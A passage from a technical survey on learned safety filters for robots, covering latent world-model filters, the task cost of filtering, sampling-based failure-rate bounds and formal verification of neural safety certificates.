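Some failures are hard to simulate. A robot arm that lifts an open bag may spill the contents, and there is no simple formula for the bag's safety margin. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore train their latent safety filters on camera images. A world model, a network trained on recorded images and actions, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on labelled images identifies which latent states are failures. The safety critic then trains on runs that the world model generates. The researchers used the filter on a physical Franka arm to stop it from spilling the contents of a bag, including when a person controlled the arm remotely.

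If the recordings come from the real robot, they already include the effects of its actual friction and delays. The world model's errors then replace the simulator's errors. They tend to be largest in situations that are rare in the recordings, and failures are usually rare. A critic trained on the world model's predictions can then count a state as safe when failure is unavoidable, because the model predicted a recovery that would not work on the real robot.

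*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the adversarial idea to this problem. During training, an adversary guided by the world model's uncertainty changes the latent states that the model predicts, in order to cause a failure. Training ends an imagined run as soon as it reaches a latent state too unlike the recorded data. The method also uses two critics and takes the lower of their scores, which counters overestimates of safety. The adversary covers errors where the model's estimated uncertainty is high, but offers less protection where the model is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

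Each of these filters is specific to one robot. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for several two-armed robots. Its input is a list of the robot's links, each with its position, velocity and place in the arm, together with features from the camera images. Representing the robot as a list of links lets the same network handle arms with different numbers of joints. They trained the filter on four robots and tested it on those four and a fifth, repeating the process so that each of the five robots was left out of training once. All the tests were in simulation, with an obstacle placed across the planned path and the planner given no information about it.

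| | Collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

Collisions fell for four of the five robots when they were left out of training, and rose from 51.6% to 56.0% for the fifth. So some knowledge of safety carries over between robots, but a filter that still allows a collision in half of all runs is not ready for hardware. Two details of the set-up may explain part of the result. The critic was trained with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the earlier example with equal margins before and after a crash, this discount makes a state seem safe if the crash is seven or more steps away, or 0.28 seconds at the filter's 25 steps per second. The filter also takes 73 milliseconds to evaluate an action, longer than the 40-millisecond step, so a real arm would keep moving during the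 evaluation, whereas a simulator can pause.

### What caution costs the task

A perfect filter changes only actions that lead out of the viable set, so the robot can still earn all the reward it could have earned safely. A filter that allows for the sim-to-real gap cannot be perfect, because it may also change safe actions. For example, a filter designed for the weaker thruster keeps the spaceship out of state 3 even if the real thruster is as strong as the simulated one. The ship then cannot do any task that requires hovering in that state.

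On the LEAP hand with motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand reached 44 fewer goals, or nearly four fewer per drop prevented. With the wrist camera, the filter prevented 42 drops and the hand reached 62 fewer goals, about one and a half per drop prevented. Whether preventing a drop justifies losing those goals depends on what the hand is holding. An operator who has to stop work after the first drop would want the filter anyway, because with motion capture the hand reached an average of 43 goals before its first drop with the filter and 32 without it.

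The filter was less useful in situations it had not trained for. When Chuang and colleagues gave the hand goals mostly outside the range used in training, it dropped the wineglass twice with the filter and twice without. The hand also reached fewer goals with the filter, between 19 and 39 out of 50 depending on the object, compared with between 28 and 42 without it. The robot picked up a rubber duck and set it upright in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. But the filter helped when the arm swung the hand around quickly. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter, compared with 32 without. When the task was to turn the lightbulb, the filter kept hold of the bulb but stopped it from turning in 3 of 10 trials with the bulb in its harder position.

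Much of the downside comes from adding a filter to a policy trained without one. Wu and colleagues added their filter to the four other policies in a simulation of the attack and defence game that they later played on hardware.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
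| Penalty | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Limit, constrained updates | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| Limit, adaptive penalty | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |

The policy trained with the filter won 78% of its games and was safe in 88%. Adding the filter to the policy in the first row lowered its win rate by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. Results for that method varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but three of the four policies lost at least nine percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy with no experience of the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, and the filter keeps interrupting it. Zhang and colleagues found the same on a simulated car, whose average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when its policy had not trained with the filter.

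Training with the filter makes it harder to correct the set later, because the policy learns to work with one particular set, including its mistakes. If the robot then refines the set during operation, the filter starts to intervene in places where it never did during training, and some of the performance loss may return until the policy is retrained.

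## What can be guaranteed about a learned safety measure, and what cannot?

"Guaranteed safe" can mean that the robot will not fail while it learns, that the finished set is correct for the model behind it, or that the physical robot will not fail when it uses the set. None of these implies another. A simulated spaceship can crash many times while learning and still produce a correct table. A real ship that only hovers in state 1 never crashes, but it learns nothing about the other states. A real ship can also crash while using a set that is correct for the simulator if its thruster is weaker than the simulated one.

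The only proven guarantee for the 2019 measure is that its table is correct after unlimited sampling. Heim and colleagues therefore say that safety can be guaranteed only once the measure has converged. The table itself does not show when this has happened. In the five-flight example, the entry for (3, 1) was 1 after both the third and fourth flights, although the correct value was 0.

An engineer can, however, test a finished set without relying on the way the learner produced it.

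### Testing a random sample of states

In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) use simulation in repeated rounds to correct the sets that DeepReach learns.

1. Draw $N$ states at random from those whose learned value exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The first round has no threshold, so it samples the whole state space.
2. Simulate the robot from each state under the learned controller until the final time $T$.
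3. If any run fails, raise $\delta$ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and return to step 1. If none fails, accept the set of states with values above $\delta$.

For example, if three runs fail and their starting states have learned values of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.31, the new threshold is 0.31. This removes every state with a value of 0.31 or less from the set, including many safe ones.

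The number of samples determines how much a round without failures proves. Suppose the controller fails from more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the states in the set. A random state then passes the test with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ independent states all pass with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To limit the chance of accepting such a bad set to $\beta$, the engineer chooses $N$ so that

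$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \leq \beta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \geq \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, this gives $13.8155/0.0010005 = 13{,}808.6$, so the engineer needs 13,809 simulated runs. Making $\beta$ ten times smaller adds about 2,300 runs, while making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the number of runs by about ten. The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, so the test works for systems that are too large for a grid.

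Each extra round gives a bad set another chance to pass, so over four rounds the probability of accepting one is at most $4\beta$. Lin and Bansal chose $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which makes this correction negligible. They used a looser formula that requires 75,683 samples at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, while the exact condition requires 36,823.

They tested whether the method could correct a poorly trained network by stopping one network's training after 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000. The network was trained to identify the states from which a car with three state variables could avoid an obstacle, and it classified some unsafe states as safe. After four rounds of correction, the set excluded the unsafe region found by a grid solver in the cross-sections they plotted. In a separate check of a million states from the corrected set, three led to a collision.

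For a system of three cars with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Five of a million test states still led to a collision. This is well within the permitted 0.1%, but it means the corrected set still contains errors.

### Allowing a few failures

A single badly misjudged state can force the algorithm to discard a large part of the set. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal therefore extend the test to sets in which some samples fail. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the bound $\varepsilon$ has to satisfy

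$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \leq \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true share is $\varepsilon$. With 13,809 samples and $\beta$ at one in a million, one failure raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.12%, and ten failures raise it to 0.25%.

In the three-car system, loosening the bound from 0.001% to 0.026% increased the certified share of the state space from 56% to 81%. In a harder problem, a rocket with six state variables had to land without entering no-go zones. No part of the learned set met a bound of 0.01%. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs and recovered a set covering 19% of the state space.

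Conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new case among earlier ones, gives the same bound. Each run gets a score, here based on its smallest safety margin. With $N$ earlier runs, a run from a new state drawn from the same source is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking. If $k$ of the earlier runs failed, the new one is safe with probability at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$, or 99.993% for 13,809 runs without a failure. This figure is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. Requiring the bound to hold with confidence $1-\beta$ gives the formula above again. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* uses this correction for its networks and treats the uncorrected set only as a candidate.

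### What the sampling bound covers

The bound limits the share of bad states, but those states can span a wide range of every variable. For example, in a box-shaped set with nine variables, a smaller box that spans 46% of each variable's range fills about 0.1% of the volume, because $0.46^9 \approx 0.001$. If the bad states fill that smaller box and the robot's task takes it there 100 times as often as random sampling does, the robot will be in a bad state about 10% of the time.

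The result also applies only to the simulator used to obtain it. If the physical robot brakes less strongly than the simulated one, the bound on the failure rate does not apply to it. The bound also does not cover a gust that the simulation omits, because Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

The test uses one controller. A safety filter with a different fallback controller needs a new test, because that controller may fail from states where the tested one succeeds.

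Finally, each run ends at time $T$, so the bound leaves out later crashes.

### Trials on the physical robot

The same formula applies to trials on hardware, where the result does not depend on a simulator. After 300 independent trials without a failure, $(1-\varepsilon)^{300} = 0.05$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.99\%$, so the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

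Testing time rises quickly as the limit gets lower. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. At ten minutes per trial, that is about three weeks of continuous operation, compared with 50 hours for 300 trials.

The engineer has to freeze the controller and the learned set before testing. The drone that tuned its own gains completed 30 safe trials, but each used different gains, chosen using earlier results, so the trials don't estimate the failure rate of any one controller. The trials also need to be independent. Three hundred walks across the same floor on the same afternoon are weak evidence about walking on a wet floor or with a worn joint.

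### How small risks add up

If a robot has a 1% chance of failing at every step, regardless of how the earlier steps went, it completes 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. It therefore has about a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps, which take two seconds at 50 decisions per second. To keep the risk below 1% for an hour at that rate, the chance of failure per step would have to be below about one in 18 million.

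Errors at different steps are often linked, which changes the total risk. For example, a filter that misjudges one kind of obstacle may make all its errors in the same few runs. If an engineer knows only that each step has a 1% risk of error, the risk of at least one error over 100 steps could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The sum of the separate risks is always an upper limit, but here it is 100%, so it provides no useful guarantee.

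A sampling bound is hard to extend to longer runs. Suppose a test shows that at most 0.1% of the states in a set lead to failure within one second. If the true share were 0.1% and the robot began every second in a new random state from the set, it would have a 97% chance of failing within an hour. A real robot moves continuously from one state to the next, so its risk may be much lower or higher, and the test does not determine which.

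The 2019 algorithm has no limit on its total risk either. With a threshold of $\gamma_{\text{caut}} = 0.8$, it may at every trial try an action with an estimated chance of almost 20% of falling short of the required safety level. SafeOpt's Gaussian-process bounds, when valid, avoid this problem because they cover all the trials jointly.

Risk does not accumulate in a control-invariant set. If the fallback policy keeps the robot in the set from any starting state inside it, the risk is zero at each step and therefore over any number of steps.

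### Proving a condition at every state

To prove that a learned set has this property, Clement, Pierro and colleagues check two conditions on a value network $V$ and a fixed backup controller $\pi$. They describe the method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026). With positive values counted as safe, the conditions for every state $s$ are

$$V(s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{margin}(s) > 0$$

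$$V(s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(T(s, \pi(s))) > 0$$

The first condition keeps failure states out of the set. The second keeps the system in the set under the backup controller, so checking a single step from every state is enough to show safety for all time. $V$ does not have to equal the true reachability value. For the spaceship with thrust 2 as the backup, any function that is positive in states 1 to 3 and negative elsewhere meets both conditions, but one that is also positive in state 4 fails because the spaceship crashes on the next step from there.

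An engineer could check a learned safety measure in a similar way. Every state-action pair with a positive estimate would have to lead to a state that is outside the failure set and also has a pair with a positive estimate. If the check passes, the learned set is a control constraint, which is enough for safety even if the measure is wrong. For example, the spaceship's table with a false zero for (3, 2) passes once it excludes every pair that leads to state 3 or below.

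When actions are continuous, a solver would have to prove that every state has a suitable action. A fixed backup controller removes the need to search for one. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) addresses how to verify learned functions of state-action pairs, which have the same form as $\Lambda_Q$.

### How a solver looks for counterexamples

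A counterexample is a state with a positive value that breaks either condition. Random testing can find counterexamples, but it can't prove that there are none among the untested states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of search falsification and distinguishes it from verification, which has to cover every case.

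Clement and colleagues can cover every case because their networks consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). If the solver assumes which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and it is easy to search for a counterexample. Their value network has 64 units, so there are up to $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

The solver rules out most of these combinations many at a time. For example, if a unit's input always lies between 0.2 and 3 in some part of the state space, the unit is always on there, and the solver can skip every combination in which it is off. If the solver eliminates all the combinations without finding a counterexample, both conditions hold everywhere.

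When the solver finds a counterexample, that state is added to the training data and training continues. Proofs are slow, so a faster search runs first, and the solver runs only when that search finds no more counterexamples. In a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, the faster search follows the network's gradient to individual counterexamples. Clement and colleagues instead train decision trees to mark regions where violations are common, then draw many training states from each region.

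The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over three training runs. The certified share is the fraction of controllable states that are in the proven set. A state is controllable if the backup controller, starting from it, stays safe for 100 steps.

| System | State variables | Gradient search: certified share | Time | Region search: certified share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 4 min | 97.4% | 2 min |
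| Wheeled robot | 3 | 94.3% | 97 min | 94.6% | 21 min |
| Model race car | 4 | none | over 150 min | 61.6% | 29 min |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 45.9% | 139 min | 45.0% | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 133 min | 69.9% | 29 min |

The robot arm, with six state variables, is the largest of these systems, and its model has linear dynamics. For the cart, more than half of the controllable states remain uncertified. Clement and colleagues think the region search's set is slightly smaller there because its box-shaped regions fit the curved boundary poorly. When they instead drew training states uniformly at random, they never reached a proof for the robot arm within 5,000 rounds of training, while the region search needed about 2,100.

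### Bounding the error of a network

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, verify networks trained in the style of DeepReach. They ask the solver to bound how badly the network violates the reachability equation anywhere in the region. If the error is at most $\varepsilon_1$ at the final time $T$ and the violation of the equation is at most $\varepsilon_2$ at every earlier time, they prove that

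$$|V_{\text{network}}(s,t) - V_{\text{true}}(s,t)| \leq \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

Every state whose learned value exceeds this total is then safe until time $T$. The solver, dReal, can handle sine and other nonlinear functions. It may return false counterexamples, but when it reports that none exists, that is a proof.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the method on a point described by its position and velocity, using a network with only 16 units. The solver, dReal, took 23 minutes to prove a total error of at most 0.30. When they asked for 0.27, it found a counterexample in 22 seconds, and after they retrained the network, the proof took another 46 minutes. The best bound they reached was 0.243, which is large for this problem because the function describing the starting region is never lower than −0.5. They say that dReal limits the size of the network in practice.

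Other methods are faster but less precise. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) covers control barrier functions, a related kind of safety certificate that limits how fast a system may approach the boundary of its safe set. The method computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's slopes and uses them to check the certificate's condition. A successful check proves that the condition holds, but a failed one may only mean that the bounds were too loose. This approach can verify larger networks than solvers such as dReal can.

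A proof can also allow for disturbances. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) verifies sets of states from which a system stays safe and settles into a chosen region under any disturbance within a known bound. It demonstrates the method on four numerical examples.

### From the proven model to the car

The proof by Clement and colleagues applies to a neural network that imitates the robot under its backup controller. The guarantee carries over to the robot only if the network matches it exactly inside the certified set. They suggest that a safety margin based on a Lipschitz constant could account for any mismatch, but the proofs in the table do not include one.

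In their race car example, the verified model has linear dynamics and treats the width of the free corridor as constant. They tested the filter in a more realistic simulator with changing corridors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. They compensated for the delay by predicting the car's next state. Over five runs, the ordinary controller crashed every time, the backup controller on its own crashed four times, and the filtered car never crashed.

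The filter also brakes whenever the predicted state is outside the certified set. The proof does not cover this braking, because a car that met the proof's assumptions would never leave the set. Five runs without a crash are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. On a one-tenth-scale physical car, the researchers report no violations on an unfamiliar track, including a run past six obstacles.

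### Comparing the guarantees

The table sets the 2019 measure beside the other methods.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 measure, table | finite, deterministic system; optimistic start; unlimited sampling of every pair | the table converges to the true measure | stopping after finitely many trials |
| 2019 measure, Gaussian process | a useful prior | nothing proven, during or after learning | abrupt edges, outdated samples |
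| SafeOpt | a safe starting point; correct bounds on the function's norm and the noise | every trial scores above the threshold, with high probability | a norm bound that is too small |
| Reachability with learned disturbances | disturbance bound correct along the boundary of one suitable level set | the robot stays out of the failure set | a stronger disturbance at that boundary |
| Grid bounds of Tabbara and colleagues | exact model; known Lipschitz constants | every state in a certified cell is safe | model error, sudden jumps at contact |
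| Sampling a learned set | independent random states; accurate simulator | a limit on the share of bad states up to time $T$ | other starting states, longer runs, model error |
| Proof for a value network | exact model of the robot under its backup controller | every state in the set is safe for all time | model error, unmodelled delays |
| Trials on the robot | independent trials under the conditions of later use | a limit on the failure rate per trial | wear, new surroundings, a changed controller |

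Safe Bayesian optimisation and the method with learned disturbances protect the robot while it learns. Grid bounds, sampling and formal proofs establish that a set is correct for a model. Trials on the robot measure physical safety directly, but they show only how often the robot stays safe.

### Why data alone cannot certify an untried action

Suppose a learner has tried eleven of the spaceship's twelve state-action pairs, all except thrust 2 in state 3. With that thrust, the original ship would hover in state 3, while the ship with the weak thruster would sink to state 4 and crash. Both ships produce the same data for the other eleven pairs. A learner that uses only this data must give the untried pair the same label for both ships, and "safe" would be wrong for the ship with the weak thruster.

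If the learner doesn't certify the untried pair, it can't certify (2, 0) either. It has tried (2, 0), which leads to state 3, but whether state 3 is viable depends on the missing entry.

The same argument works for any robot and any amount of data, as long as some action remains untried. There is always a second transition map that agrees with every recorded result but in which the next untried action leads immediately to failure. To certify that action, an engineer needs an assumption that rules out the second map, such as a Lipschitz constant.

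Trials can refute an assumption of this kind, but they can't confirm it. If two controller gains 0.1 apart score 5 and 3, the slope between them is 20, so a Lipschitz constant of 10 is too small. A thousand pairs with gentler slopes would not prove that 10 is large enough, because the score could still drop steeply between two tested gains. The same is true of a disturbance bound, which a single stronger gust would disprove, and of a norm bound for SafeOpt, which noise-free data can show to be too small.

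Knowing how the robot is built can support an assumption in ways that trials cannot. An engineer who has measured a motor's maximum torque can rule out every transition map that requires more. Friction, contact and wear are harder to bound because they vary with the surroundings. The assumption that the same action in the same state always has the same result also depends on the robot observing everything relevant. If the thruster weakens as it heats up and the state does not include temperature, a state-action pair that worked once can fail the next time.

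The sampling tests instead assume that later states come from the same distribution as the tested ones. In a simulator, an engineer can ensure this by drawing the states at random. On a physical robot, an operator can randomise the starting positions, but not the condition of the battery next month. The conclusion is also weaker, because sampling shows only that bad states are probably uncommon. It cannot certify a particular untried action, since another system could give the same test results and still respond differently to that action.

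A robot can keep testing its assumptions while it operates, as the quadrotor near the fan did. This protects the robot only if the evidence arrives while a safe action is still available. If a foot slips without warning, the robot may detect the error only when it can no longer avoid a fall.
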